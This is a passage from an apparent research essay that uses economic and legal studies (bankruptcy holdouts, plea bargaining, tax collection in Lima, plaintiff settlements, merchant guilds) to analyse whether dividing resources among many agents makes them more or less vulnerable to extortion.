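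In the simplest version of their formula, where each side's share is proportional to its spending, *N* creditors win

1/(*N* + 1)

of the disputed sum. Under the equal-split bargaining in Carol's example, *N* lenders win *N*/(*N* + 1) of the gain. Ten lenders thus get ten elevenths when a deal needs their consent, and one eleventh when they have to fight for their money. If the disputed sum is $80,000, a single creditor spends $20,000 and wins $40,000. Ten creditors spend about $660 between them and win about $7,300.

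Bris and Welch still find that a company may want many creditors, because total spending on the fight falls from $40,000 with one creditor to about $7,300 with ten. Creditors who expect to lose in a bankruptcy charge more interest beforehand, so they are no worse off on average, and the company benefits because less money goes to lawyers. Having fewer creditors may also have advantages. For example, a single lender has more reason to monitor the managers, and a company that accepts a strong creditor signals that it does not expect to go bankrupt.

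As a first test, Bris and Welch collected 63 corporate bankruptcies filed in New York courts between 1995 and 2000. They compared what secured creditors, who have first claim on particular assets, received with what they were entitled to. For each additional secured creditor, the result was worse by about one percent of the secured claims. This is weak support for their model, because the regression explained only 6 percent of the variation and mainly concerned how secured creditors fared against unsecured ones, who had a committee to represent them and help with their legal costs. Owners received money that should have gone to creditors in only three cases, too few to show whether having more creditors helps a company take advantage of them.

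### Offers that punish the last holdout

Even when lenders need only withhold consent, a borrower may be able to make refusal costly. If a company asks its bondholders for a concession, each would rather hold out and let the others save the company. Such free-riding on others' payments protects victims against a joint demand. Hege and Mella-Barral (2000), in *Collateral, Renegotiation and the Value of Diffusely Held Debt*, therefore assume that a threat to default works against a single lender but fails against many who do not coordinate. They then give the company another way to seek concessions.

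The company can offer to exchange the old bonds for new ones that pay less but rank ahead of the old ones if it goes bankrupt. Suppose ten bondholders are each owed $100, and the company's assets would bring $600 in a bankruptcy. The company offers new bonds worth $70 each. If these had the same rank as the old ones, a bondholder who refused while the other nine accepted would get $100 if the company survived and about $82 if it failed. Accepting would bring $70 or $60, so everyone would refuse.

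If the new bonds rank first, nine of them account for $630, more than the company's assets are worth. The last holdout would get $100 if the company survived, but nothing if it failed. Accepting is better unless its chance of survival is above two in three. A bondholder who expects the others to accept may therefore accept too, even though all ten would prefer that everyone refuse.

The old bonds may contain a promise that no later debt will rank ahead of them. Companies can get around this with an "exit consent", which lets bondholders exchange their bonds only if they vote to remove the promise. Bondholders vote to remove it so that they can join the exchange, and once it is gone, nobody wants to be left with the old bonds. Hege and Mella-Barral cite studies of American exchange offers in which 28 to 76 percent of the offers included higher-ranking debt. In one of these samples, a third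 of the exchange offers and half of the tender offers (offers to buy the bonds back) included exit consents.

The company can repeat this divide-and-conquer tactic. Bondholders know that it may ask for more concessions later, so they give up interest only in exchange for collateral that limits what it can take from them. In the model, the company makes offer after offer until it has pledged all its assets, so the bondholders' original claim on the unpledged assets is worthless.

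Yet Hege and Mella-Barral conclude that a company can always borrow more from dispersed lenders than from a single one, and that it pays them less for the risk of default. Exchange offers extract less from many lenders than the threat of default extracts from one, because the company must give up collateral for each concession. Dispersion protects lenders only partly, but they lend more because they have less to fear. The result depends on a well-designed contract. With too little collateral at the start, the company would make its exchange offers too early, and with too much, it could not get relief when it needed it.

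### Loans, bonds and governments

If splitting a loan among many lenders deters strategic default, lenders should do it most where courts are least able to make borrowers pay. Esty and Megginson (2003), in *Creditor Rights, Enforcement, and Debt Ownership Structure*, tested this with loans for individual projects, which are usually shared by a group of banks called a syndicate. They compared countries' legal risks with how widely banks had divided the loans, using 495 loan tranches (portions of loans) worth $151 billion in total, to borrowers in 61 countries. Their study is one of several that found borrowers using more banks where lenders had weaker legal protection, and interpreted this as a defence against strategic default.

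Aghaee, Bretscher and Rossi (2025), in *Corporate Debt Structure Around the World*, combined records of bank loans and bonds for 10,136 companies in 52 countries between 2002 and 2021. They confirmed that companies borrow from more banks where investors have less protection. But when they included bonds, total debt was most dispersed in countries with strong protection. Smaller companies accounted for most of this difference, because the largest companies, almost wherever they are based, can sell bonds to international investors.

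The two findings are compatible. A few banks can each watch a borrower and take it to court, so adding another bank may make bluffing more expensive for the borrower. Thousands of small bondholders have little reason to fight, as Bris and Welch's model predicts, and may lend only where the law protects them without much effort. Aghaee and colleagues also find that companies in countries with weak protection borrow for shorter periods, which lets lenders leave sooner. But neither study shows that dividing a loan among more banks made borrowers repay more often. Countries differ in many ways besides their laws, and lenders may share a loan just to limit how much any one of them can lose.

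Government debt shows more clearly what holdouts can gain and who loses as a result. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and by 2010 the holders of about 93 percent of the affected bonds had accepted new ones at a steep loss. A few investment funds refused and sued in New York. In 2012 a court barred Argentina from paying those who had accepted unless it also paid the holdouts in full. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with the main holdouts in 2016, on much better terms than the others had received.

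The funds succeeded partly because they had bought enough debt to make years of litigation worthwhile, which fits Bris and Welch's view that concentrated creditors fight harder. Their victory did not protect the other bondholders, whose payments stopped while the dispute went on. Argentina was in a severe economic crisis when it originally defaulted, so the default was not simply a bluff. Bolton mentions his theoretical work with Olivier Jeanne, in which governments can end up with debt that is excessively hard to restructure because nothing stops new lenders from weakening the position of earlier ones. In such a case, lenders harm one another and the country by making a deal harder to reach.

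### Applying the models to other threats

Lenders can take away most of Carol's or the banker's bargaining power by seizing the machines or the loans, because both threaten to withhold something. Alice's ten victims can't do this to her, because she threatens to destroy something and her button works just as well after they retaliate. A rush to seize her money might deter her from making the threat, but it wouldn't stop her from carrying out a threat she had made.

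Carol also needs every lender's agreement to keep her business intact, whereas Alice can spare her victims without their consent. If five payments satisfy her, she needs nothing from the other five victims. The victims would regain their bargaining advantage if Alice wanted something that only the whole group could give her, such as ten neighbouring plots of land for a road. Each owner could block her plan, so a demand that all ten sell cheaply would meet the same obstacle as Carol's request for debt relief.

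Unlike the ten, lenders can also charge for the risk in advance. In Bris and Welch's model, creditors can lose everything in a bankruptcy without being worse off overall, because they have received higher interest in return. The ten never agreed to do business with Alice and receive nothing for the danger she puts them in.

The idea of giving each member a private reward for resisting could carry over. A depositor who joins a bank run has no reason to free-ride, because those at the front of the line keep the money they withdraw. Similarly, if a court could seize a threatener's property, a rule that let the first victims to sue keep what they recovered could give each victim a selfish reason to resist. The rule would not help against a threatener who was anonymous or whose property the court could not seize.

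The models also complicate Baumann's suggestion that subagents would be harder to extort if they coordinated perfectly. He means coordinating to retaliate, which would solve the problem Bris and Welch describe. But Carol's two lenders are protected because they bargain separately, and the depositors because they cannot agree to wait. If Carol's lenders negotiated as one, she could offer them the same $80,000 she would have offered a single lender, and they would have the same reason to accept.

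## Why splitting could expose victims, who can be threatened one at a time

Carol's lenders were safe partly because she needed all of them to agree, and a joint demand fails when too few victims pay. A threatener who makes separate demands avoids both problems. She can take money from one victim and still be just as able to threaten the others. In the strongest version of the case against splitting, a threatener who can hurt only one member of a group still takes nearly everything from all of them.

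### One punishment for ten victims

Suppose Alice has a weaker button than before. She can press it only once, at almost no cost to herself, and it destroys the $1,000 belonging to one person of her choice. If Bob still owned the whole $10,000, he could lose only $1,000, so he would pay at most that much to stop her. If the ten owners decided together, they would also pay at most $1,000, or $100 each.

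Now suppose the ten decide separately, and Alice says she will pick her target at random from those who refuse. If everyone refuses, each has a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000, an average loss of $100. Someone who refuses alone loses $1,000 for certain. So for any demand between $100 and $1,000, everyone paying and everyone refusing are both equilibria. At $500, for example, a victim should pay if nobody else refuses, and should refuse if at least two others do. Alice can rely only on demands below $100, which are worth paying whatever the others do.

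She may still do better than that. Suppose each victim thinks the number of other refusers is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, the "Laplacian" belief that Morris and Shin use. Refusing then costs each victim about $293 on average, so Alice could collect about $2,930 in total, nearly three times what she could get from Bob.

With a priority list she can get far more. Alice numbers the victims from one to ten and announces that she will punish whichever refuser has the lowest number. Number one will lose $1,000 by refusing, whatever the others do, and so pays any amount below $1,000. Number two can work this out, and so knows that refusing would make number two the target. The same reasoning applies down to number ten. If Alice asks each of them for $999, she collects $9,990 and never presses the button. Splitting here raises her takings from just under $1,000 to almost $10,000,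 the reverse of what it could do when one button threatened everybody and all ten had to pay.

Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022) prove a general version in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*. A government wants a payment from each of many people but can collect by force from only a fraction of them, say a tenth. If it picks refusers at random and asks for anything between a tenth of the debt and the whole debt, everyone may pay or everyone may refuse. If it announces beforehand the order in which it will pursue refusers, everyone paying is the only outcome left once people rule out choices that could never be sensible, then choices that made sense only if others might make those, and so on.

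The tactic works because the victims are different people. Bob would insist that Alice give up her button before he paid her $999, because otherwise she could make the same threat again tomorrow. The first of ten victims, however, becomes safe by paying and loses nothing if Alice then threatens the second. Each of the ten would be glad if somebody else refused and used up the button, but nobody wants to be the one who refuses.

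The argument assumes that the victims know the order and that Alice can see who has refused and punish that person in particular. The victims must also believe that she would press the button and that she hasn't already done so. A single refusal can therefore defeat the extortion. If number one refuses and she presses the button, the other nine are safe, so they could defeat it by promising to compensate number one, if number one trusted the promise.

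Some people will also refuse because they have no money. In Chassang and colleagues' model, each of them uses up a punishment and pays nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 victims, a fifth of whom cannot pay, and the threatener can punish 100. The first 500 people on the list include about 100 who cannot pay, and punishing them uses up all the punishments. The other 400 pay, and everyone further down the list refuses. In Alice's case, if each victim has a 10 percent chance of refusing whatever happens, and she works down the list until someone refuses, she collects about $5,860 on average. Bob, with the same chance of refusing, would bring her about $900 on average.

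Finally, the tenth victim has to trust the other nine to reason correctly. In lab experiments, Chassang and colleagues found that punishing people in a known order raised payments more than punishing them at random only when players were updated on their rank as people ahead of them paid. Alice could provide these updates by collecting in order and showing each victim that the previous ones have paid.

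### How prosecutors obtain guilty pleas

Plea bargaining closely resembles the priority list. Most American prosecutors have far more cases than they can take to trial, yet most defendants plead guilty in exchange for a lighter sentence. The prosecutor, like Alice, obtains concessions from many people with a threat that she can carry out against only a few. Plea bargaining is not extortion in the sense used here, since the prosecutor threatens to punish people for crimes they may have committed.

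In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) see a paradox in plea bargaining. If all defendants refused to plead guilty, the prosecutor would have to drop most of the charges or offer much more lenient terms, so for most defendants the alternative to pleading guilty might be no prosecution at all. Supporters of plea bargaining say it gives defendants an additional option, and critics say prosecutors coerce defendants by threatening them with trial. Both assume that a defendant who refuses a bargain will go to trial.

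A reputation for toughness doesn't resolve the paradox, because a prosecutor can't build one when everyone knows she lacks the staff and money to back it up.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing one opponent with a single bullet. If the soldiers all charged, they would lose at most one man, and each would rather take that small risk than surrender. The opponent can stop them by threatening to shoot whoever charges first. The prosecutor can do the same by ranking the defendants by importance. Those at the top know that she has the resources to try them, so they plead guilty. Their pleas free those resources for the next group, making the threat against them just as credible.

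The prosecutor may not need to publish the list. Defendants know that prosecutors care more about serious crimes, so they expect murder to rank above manslaughter, and manslaughter above theft. When priorities are unclear, some defendants will hold out because they don't know whether they are likely targets. A prosecutor with more resources can tolerate some holdouts, but one with very few has to make her priorities "crystal clear".

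The defendants don't organize because most of them have never met, and the prosecutor can start bargaining with suspects before she charges them. Even if they could all talk to one another, no court would enforce a contract that penalized a defendant for pleading guilty. Small criminal gangs sometimes hold together, but prosecutors often break them up by offering one member a favorable deal, or by threatening to offer it to an accomplice. Fear of revenge only partly deters defendants from pleading guilty, because a plea is easier to keep secret than a decision to testify.

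Defense lawyers might coordinate on their clients' behalf. A New York public defender told the law professor Albert Alschuler that when prosecutors began treating forgery as worse than robbery, forgery defendants refused to plead guilty to felonies, and the prosecutors soon gave way. But a Manhattan prosecutor told Alschuler that a strike by defense lawyers would end once a few defendants went to trial and received stiff sentences. A lawyer who joins such a strike also sacrifices some clients for the others, which conflicts with the duty of loyalty to each client. And if public defenders became too good at coordinating, the state could hand their cases to separate private lawyers.

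Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also consider letting each defendant sign a binding promise never to plead guilty. If many signed, the prosecutor would have to drop most of their cases. But she would still take the defendants at the top of her list to trial, so they would not sign. The next defendants would then be at the top of the list of signers, and they would opt out too. The same reasoning would repeat down the list, so the group would fall apart even though no signer could break the promise.

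This is a serious problem for subagents who hope to protect themselves by committing never to pay. Being able to make binding commitments is not enough if each subagent decides alone whether to commit after learning its place on the list. The unraveling would not occur if they had to commit before anyone knew the order, because each would face only an equal share of the risk.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar do not conclude that defendants would gain from a ban on plea bargaining. Prosecutors' budgets are small partly because most defendants plead guilty, and without pleas, legislatures would probably spend more or make trials cheaper. Similarly, if all ten victims refused, a threatener who had bought only one button because one was enough might buy nine more, or she might decide that the scheme was no longer worthwhile.

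### Tipping a group from refusing to paying

When punishments are scarce, people who refuse a threat protect one another by their numbers, and this protection weakens as the group shrinks. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) describes the same effect in crime. Offenders, like prey animals, are safer in numbers, because a high crime rate spreads the available punishments over more offenses. This lowers the risk of punishment for each one and keeps the crime rate high. A low crime rate can sustain itself in the same way, so two towns with the same laws and police budgets may have very different amounts of crime.

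Kleiman later developed the idea with Beau Kilmer. In a two-person example, Al and Ben must each obey a rule that costs $10 to follow. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one of them. Al chooses first, and Ben sees his choice. If Al breaks the rule, Ben can pay $10 to comply or take an even chance of a $15 penalty, which costs $7.50 on average, so he breaks the rule too. Al can foresee this, so both break it and one is punished.

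If the authorities could punish both Al and Ben, both would comply and neither would be punished. But the authorities can get the same result when they can punish only one, by announcing that Al comes first. Al complies, which leaves Ben as the only possible target, so he complies too. This also works if Ben comes first, because Al knows that Ben will comply and leave him as the only target.

An enforcer can bring a large group into compliance in stages. Kleiman recommends concentrating on a small set of offenders, warning them directly of the consequences, and moving on to others once the first set complies. A temporary increase in enforcement capacity can have a lasting effect if it tips the group from widespread violation to widespread compliance. An extortionist could likewise hire extra men for a month, get every shop on a street to pay, and then let most of the men go.

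Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tested the method on 13,432 people who were late with property taxes in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. The district's strongest tool was garnishment, or taking the money from a debtor's bank account, but it could issue only about 400 garnishment orders a month. The researchers randomly selected part of the sample and ranked those debtors every week. The top 400 received a deadline, on average six weeks away, before garnishment. The next 400 were told that garnishment would come within 12 weeks and that they could move up at any time. The rest of the ranked group received only a notice of what they owed and a warning that they might move up. Debtors outside this group went through the district's usual process. Officials notified them all at once, sent legal writs to most of them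 and later garnished some, mainly those with large debts.

Over five months, the district garnished almost the same number of people under each method, 533 with the ranking and 531 without. With the ranking, it raised 9.2 percent more money, or about 7.5 percent more after correcting for a few large payments, and used about a third as many notices and writs.

The method worked, but the taxpayers did not reason their way down the list as the theory predicts. People in the top group became much more likely to pay, those in the second group only slightly more likely, and those in the last group slightly less likely. Most people seem to respond only when their own turn comes, and often slowly even then, which limits how fast an enforcer can reuse the same threat. The gain was far smaller than the tenfold difference in Alice's case, partly because the usual process was already effective. The district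 normally collects most of its taxes in the end, and a legal writ alone had about as much effect as a place in the top group. The experiment shows that ordering threats helps a capable enforcer somewhat, but it doesn't show how much a weak threatener could take from people who would otherwise all refuse.

### When the threatener would rather hold fire

Alice's list assumes that she would press the button if number one refused. But a threatener with only one punishment has a reason to save it, since she can't frighten anyone after using it. Jehiel and Leduc (2025), in *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, study this problem in a model of political protest. Activists get chances to speak out at random times, and speaking out is worthwhile only if enough others do it too. An opponent, such as a government, also gets chances at random times to punish a randomly chosen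 activist who has spoken out, but it can punish only a limited number of times.

All the activists speak out if the opponent is slow, because a crowd shares the risk by the time the opponent can act, but a quick opponent can punish the first speaker before a crowd forms. Jehiel and Leduc show that a quick opponent with a single punishment can silence an entire movement if the movement is worth joining only when it has enough members.

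Refusing an extortionist is a little different, because a victim who refuses keeps the money even if nobody else refuses. Suppose Alice demands $300 from each of a long line of people, and she can react quickly but cannot tell refusers apart, so she would punish one of them at random. If she punishes the first person who refuses, everyone who comes later will refuse. If she waits, a second refuser would face an even chance of losing $1,000, which is worse than paying $300, so the people still to come will pay. Alice therefore does better to wait, and in the model the first refuser, oddly, escapes.

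A second person can refuse safely for the same reason. After a third refusal, however, she would gain nothing by waiting, because a fourth person would risk only $250 on average by refusing and would refuse anyway. She would therefore press the button. A third person who refused would face a one in three chance of losing $1,000, an average loss of about $333, so the third person pays and at most two people refuse.

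Now suppose Alice demands $600. After one refusal, the next person would expect to lose $500 on average by refusing, which is less than the demand, so they would refuse anyway and Alice has nothing to gain by waiting. The first person to refuse can therefore expect to lose $1,000, so nobody refuses. Within this range, the larger demand meets less resistance because the threat behind it is more believable. Jehiel and Leduc compare the smaller demand to a threat to use a nuclear weapon over a minor offense. The target may doubt that anyone would use up such a scarce and terrible weapon for so little.

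Alice can avoid the problem if she can identify refusers and commit to punishing the first one. Nobody then wants to be first, and she doesn't need to be especially quick. Without such a commitment, everyone may still comply, but the first few people may instead refuse and go unpunished. Operation Ceasefire, an American program to reduce gang killings, used a similar rule. According to Kapon and colleagues, the police publicly prioritized homicides in the order they occurred, which discouraged any gang from starting the violence.

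People are harder to deter when they all act at the same moment. If speaking out together is worth $300 to each activist and the punishment costs $1,000, an opponent who picks targets at random must be able to punish at least 30 percent of the group, or 300 people out of 1,000, to rule out a mass protest. Jehiel and Leduc conclude that street demonstrations still have a purpose in the age of social media because they dilute the punishment. But acting together protects people only if the opponent has not named its targets in advance. If Alice's ten victims already know whom she will punish first, they are no safer answering her on the same morning.

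### Asking different victims for different amounts

A threatener can also divide a group by offering some members better terms. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) treats the phrase as a loose label for a family of related tactics, which it classifies using a stag hunt and an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Members may abandon the group for safety in a stag hunt, and for a quick gain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper applies this classification to subjects including labor law, bankruptcy and imperial rule.

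To see how unequal terms work, suppose a gang threatens two shopkeepers, Dan and Eve, with $1,000 of damage to each shop unless its owner pays. A guard who can keep the gang away charges $600 whether he protects one shop or both, but he protects only those who hire him. If both owners refuse to pay the gang, they can share the guard for $300 each. If only one refuses, that owner has to pay the whole $600.

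If Dan and Eve decided together, they would pay the gang no more than $600 in total. If the gang asks each of them for $450, they may both pay, since refusing alone would cost $600, or they may both refuse and hire the guard. The gang can remove this uncertainty by asking Dan for $299 and Eve for $599. Dan pays, because refusing would cost him at least $300 even if Eve joined him. Eve then has nobody to share the guard with, so she pays too. The gang collects $898, almost 50% more than the two would have paid together. Compared with sharing the cost of the guard, Dan saves $1 and Eve loses $299.

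If the gang could be sure that each shopkeeper expected the other to pay, it could ask both for $599 and collect $1,198. It gives Dan a discount so that it doesn't have to rely on their expectations. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what happens when the party making the offers can't steer people towards the equilibrium it prefers, or can't offer different people different terms. The effects depend on whether people become more or less willing to accept as others accept. Dan's payment makes Eve more willing to pay, so a rule that forced the gang to treat them alike would help them. If the gang also couldn't steer their expectations, it could safely ask for only $299 each. Under a joint demand that five payments will satisfy, however, one more person agreeing to pay can make the others less willing.

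The gang also has to choose who gets the discount. Suppose Dan's shop is larger, so he would pay $400 of the guard's fee and Eve would pay $200. If the gang gives Dan the discount, it can ask him for $399 and Eve for $599, a total of $998. If it gives Eve the discount, it can ask her for only $199 and Dan for $599, a total of $798. The gang should therefore start with Dan, because sharing the guard would save him less than it would save Eve.

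Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finds the best order for making offers in a wide class of such situations. He gives each person a weight that reflects, roughly, how much the others' choices matter to that person, and shows that the offers should go from the lowest weight to the highest. The first person gets an offer worth accepting whatever the others do, the next gets one worth accepting if the first accepts, and so on. This scheme is best for anyone making offers who is sufficiently pessimistic about which equilibrium the group will choose. In a network, Chan finds that the order depends on how much each member values the network compared with how much that member's actions matter to neighbors, and that the pattern of connections has no effect on it.

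### More plaintiffs, less money

Dan and Eve are vulnerable because resistance has a fixed cost that they can share only if they both resist. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2007) analyzes the same weakness in plaintiffs who sue one defendant and share the trial costs, and models what happens as the group grows. A plaintiff who settles leaves the others to pay more of those costs. The defendant is paying compensation rather than extorting money, but can exploit the group in the same way.

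Suppose a company has caused $100,000 in damage, a court would award that sum to the plaintiffs in equal shares, and the plaintiffs' side of a trial costs $30,000 regardless of how many take part. A single plaintiff would gain $70,000 from a trial and would settle for that. Two plaintiffs would gain $35,000 each by going to trial together, but either would gain only $20,000 by going alone. The company can therefore offer one of them $35,000 and the other $20,000, and settle for a total of $55,000.

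The table shows the lowest total settlement the company can reach if it makes all its offers at once, and the lowest if it approaches the plaintiffs one at a time.

| Number of plaintiffs | If they decide as one | Separate offers made at once | Separate offers made in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 2 | $70,000 | $55,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $70,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 |
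| 10 | $70,000 | about $37,100 | $0 |
| Very many | $70,000 | about $33,900 | $0 |

If the company makes offers to ten plaintiffs simultaneously, three get nothing and the most favored gets $7,000, but if it approaches them one at a time, all ten get nothing. The first plaintiff knows that if he turns down an offer of zero, the company will settle with the other nine and leave him to spend $30,000 on a trial that would bring him $10,000. He gives up, and each of the others then faces the same choice and gives up too. The company would have to offer someone more than zero only after three others had refused.

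Letting the plaintiffs name their own terms doesn't help when none of them could afford to sue alone. The company can accept every demand except the highest, and the plaintiff left out then has to drop the case. To avoid being left out, each tries to ask for less than the others, until they are all asking for nothing. Banning unequal settlements doesn't help either when the company approaches the plaintiffs in turn, because it offers them all zero.

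Carol's lenders gained from their numbers because she needed every lender's consent. Here each additional plaintiff makes the others easier to do without.

Che and Spier also consider plaintiffs who know more about their own losses than the company does. Some cases then go to trial, but fewer than if the plaintiffs acted together. This favors splitting if the main concern is threats that people carry out, since divided victims give in more easily and fewer conflicts end in harm. But Che and Spier note that a company that expects to settle cheaply has less reason to prevent accidents. Similarly, an extortionist who expects easy victims has more reason to make threats.

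### Secret offers and unclear lists

Whether a group can be divided in these ways depends on what its members know about one another's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone sees all the offers, but not when the offers are private and people hold "passive" beliefs. Someone with passive beliefs who receives an unexpected offer assumes the others' offers haven't changed.

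The gang gives Dan a discount so that Eve can see he is certain to pay. If she can't see his terms, the discount doesn't influence her, and the gang has no reason to give it. Secret offers therefore rule out unequal treatment of two people in the same position, but they may not save the shopkeepers. If Dan expects Eve to pay, he will pay up to $600 himself, and she will do the same if she expects him to pay. The gang could then ask each of them for the higher price, $599, and take $1,198, more than it got by openly favoring Dan.

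An unclear order helps the victims more reliably. Suppose the ten know only that Alice will look for a target among numbers one to five before the rest. If all five refuse, each has a one in five chance of losing $1,000, so the most she can be sure of getting from each is just under $200. Once they have paid, the same is true of the other five, so she collects just under $2,000 in total. If the victims know the order up to pairs, she can be sure of just under $5,000. If they know nothing about the order, she can be sure of just under $1,000, the same as she could get from Bob.

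Alice can make up for the confusion with more buttons. With two, she can threaten both members of a pair and again collect almost $10,000. This illustrates Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's point that clear priorities can replace resources. Victims who can hide their identities, or conceal whether they have paid, can therefore increase the resources needed to extort them, even if they never act together.

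But Alice doesn't have to publish a complete list. She can visit one person, set a deadline and say nothing about the others. That person knows they are the target, which is all the first person on the list needed to know. Once they pay, Alice can move on to someone else. The Lima taxpayers responded best to this kind of threat.

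## Why acting as one could protect better than splitting

A single Bob can use everything he owns against Alice, and he cannot rely on anyone else to resist her for him. If his money were split among ten owners, they could recover some of this strength by promising to avenge one another or by insuring whoever refuses to pay. They may not need promises if they all want the same thing.

### Retaliating together

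In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he will certainly press it, Alice's possible loss rises to $2,500, so demanding $1,000 is worthwhile for her only if the chance that he gives in is above 71 percent.

Suppose the ten own this button together and Alice threatens just one of them. She demands $100, and destroying that member's $1,000 would cost her $50. If nobody would avenge the member, she needs only a one in three chance of being paid to break even. If the group is certain to avenge the member, she gains $100 if paid but loses $2,050 if she is refused and carries out the threat, so she needs a chance above 95 percent.

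The ten seem much safer than Bob here only because Alice is demanding less money. If she threatened to destroy a tenth of Bob's money unless he paid $100, she would face the same possible loss of $2,050. If she demanded $100 from all ten at once, her possible gain and loss would go back to $1,000 and $2,500. So with perfect coordination, the ten are exactly as safe as Bob.

The other nine also probably would not pay for revenge. The victim has nothing left, so they would have to split the $1,000 cost, at about $111 each, and would recover none of the lost money. If Alice would otherwise demand $100 from each of them once, giving in is cheaper than revenge. Revenge is worthwhile only if it also discourages later demands, from her or from others, and even then each of the nine would rather let the other eight pay for it.

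A milder revenge may be enough. If Alice thinks a member will pay nine times out of ten, the threat is unprofitable when she loses more than $900 after a refusal. Pressing her button already costs her $50, so the group has to add just over $850. If every $1 the group spends destroys $2 of her money, as with Bob's button, this costs the nine about $47 each.

If the group takes revenge only when Alice carries out her threat, that does nothing for a frightened member who pays. Baumann therefore also considers punishing the threat itself, whether or not she carries it out. Alice would then lose $1,900 overall, even after collecting her $100, but the group would spend $1,000 in response to a $100 loss. He warns that preparations for revenge may look just like preparations for extortion, and that a willingness to retaliate can escalate a conflict until both sides do very badly.

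Medieval merchants may have solved part of this problem. A ruler who robbed one foreign merchant lost little if only that merchant stopped trading with him. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds emerged because they allowed rulers to make believable promises of safety. A guild could respond to the abuse of one merchant by withdrawing the trade of all its members. In their model, the guild also had to be able to discipline its own members, who could profit by breaking the embargo.

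Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute this last point. They find that guilds needed the power to restrict membership but did not need to enforce embargoes among their own members. Joining an embargo is in any case easier than carrying out Bob's kind of revenge, because a merchant who stays away at least keeps his goods out of the ruler's reach.

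### Sharing the loss

When Alice can punish only once, a priority list lets her collect $9,990 from ten people, because the first person on the list would bear the whole cost of refusing. Suppose each of the ten puts $100 into a fund that pays $1,000 to the first person she punishes. The first person on the list can then refuse without losing more than the others. If Alice destroys $1,000 of that person's money, the fund replaces it. She has then used her only punishment, and each member has lost $100.

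Everyone is therefore better off relying on the fund than paying if Alice asks for more than $100 each. If she asks for less, the group does better to pay, but the fund's rules would have to require it, because a fully insured member has no reason to pay even $1. With such a rule, Alice can collect at most about $1,000, the same as she could get from Bob with this weaker button.

Even a partly filled fund helps. If it holds $500, number one loses only $500 by refusing, so Alice has to ask for less than that. She then collects just under $5,000 in total instead of almost $10,000. If she lowers her demand and everyone pays, the fund can return the deposits.

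The promise to compensate number one has to be binding. Once Alice has pressed her button, the other nine are safe and gain nothing by paying, so number one can count only on money already in the fund or on pledges that someone will enforce. But the members don't have to bind themselves to refuse. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's defendants would abandon a pact against plea bargains because those at the top of the prosecutor's list would be harmed by it, and insurance removes that reason for leaving.

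Raising the money is harder, because a refusal that uses up Alice's only button protects everyone, including people who gave nothing. Suppose she has already demanded $500 from each of the ten. Six contributions of $100 are enough to make refusing the better choice for number one, so everyone would like to be among the four who keep their money. The same free-riding hurts Alice when she needs five payments out of ten, but here she benefits if too few people contribute.

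The group could refuse to compensate anyone who hadn't contributed. That would give people near the top of the list a strong reason to join, but the tenth person would risk little by staying out. It is therefore better to set up the fund before anyone knows the order, when each member is equally likely to need it.

Armstrong's post *Blackmail, continued* discusses threats against whole groups. One reader proposed in response a mutual fund against blackmail whose members would clearly signal that they belonged. Another suggested that the group reward whoever could refuse at the lowest cost. If one of the ten owned only $200, the group could cover that person's loss for $20 each and still use up Alice's button. But Alice could avoid this by leaving the poorest member off her list.

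Insurance spreads losses without reducing them. If Alice can punish three people, a united refusal costs the group $3,000, so it is worthwhile only if she demands more than $300 from each person. If she can punish all ten, a united refusal leaves nobody with money to compensate the others.

### Members who want the same thing

So far the ten have been own-stake agents, each of whom cares only about their own money. Shared-goal agents all care about the same total. Ten trustees who each hold part of a charity's money might be shared-goal agents, if they care only about how much the charity has in total.

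Agents that share a goal can defeat the priority list without a fund. The first agent on the list refuses because refusing costs the group $1,000, while giving in would cost the group $9,990. That agent doesn't care whose account the $1,000 comes from. The agents would also take revenge together whenever the group as a whole would gain more than it lost.

Such agents have no motive to free-ride, but they can still miscoordinate. Suppose Alice makes a joint demand that five payments of $100 will satisfy. If the ten agents can talk, they choose five people to pay. If they can't, each has to guess what the others will do. If they all follow the same strategy, the best one is for each to pay with probability of about 0.82. Own-stake agents in the same position pay with probability 0.67.

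| | Own-stake agents | Shared-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that too few pay | 7% | 0.3% |
| Average loss to the whole group | $1,408 | $857 |
| Average amount Alice collects | $669 | $823 |

The shared-goal agents lose less because Alice almost never presses her button, but they also pay her more, which makes the threat more attractive to her. The same happens when she requires all ten to pay. An own-stake member needs at least a 10 percent chance that the other nine will pay before risking $100 to save $1,000. A shared-goal member risks $100 to save $10,000, so a 1 percent chance is enough. Shared goals therefore make separate demands less effective and joint demands more effective.

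Copying an agent does not always produce agents with shared goals. If Bob wants his money to go to a particular charity, ten copies of him share that goal. But if he wants to be rich himself, each copy wants wealth for himself, so the copies are own-stake agents even though they are identical.

### Copies that decide alike

Exact copies with the same information make the same choice, though not necessarily a good one, so either all ten pay or all ten refuse. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

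An agent who follows causal decision theory defects, because defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. An agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's theory treats the two choices as one calculation carried out in two places. She cooperates because that is the result of the calculation that would be best for her.

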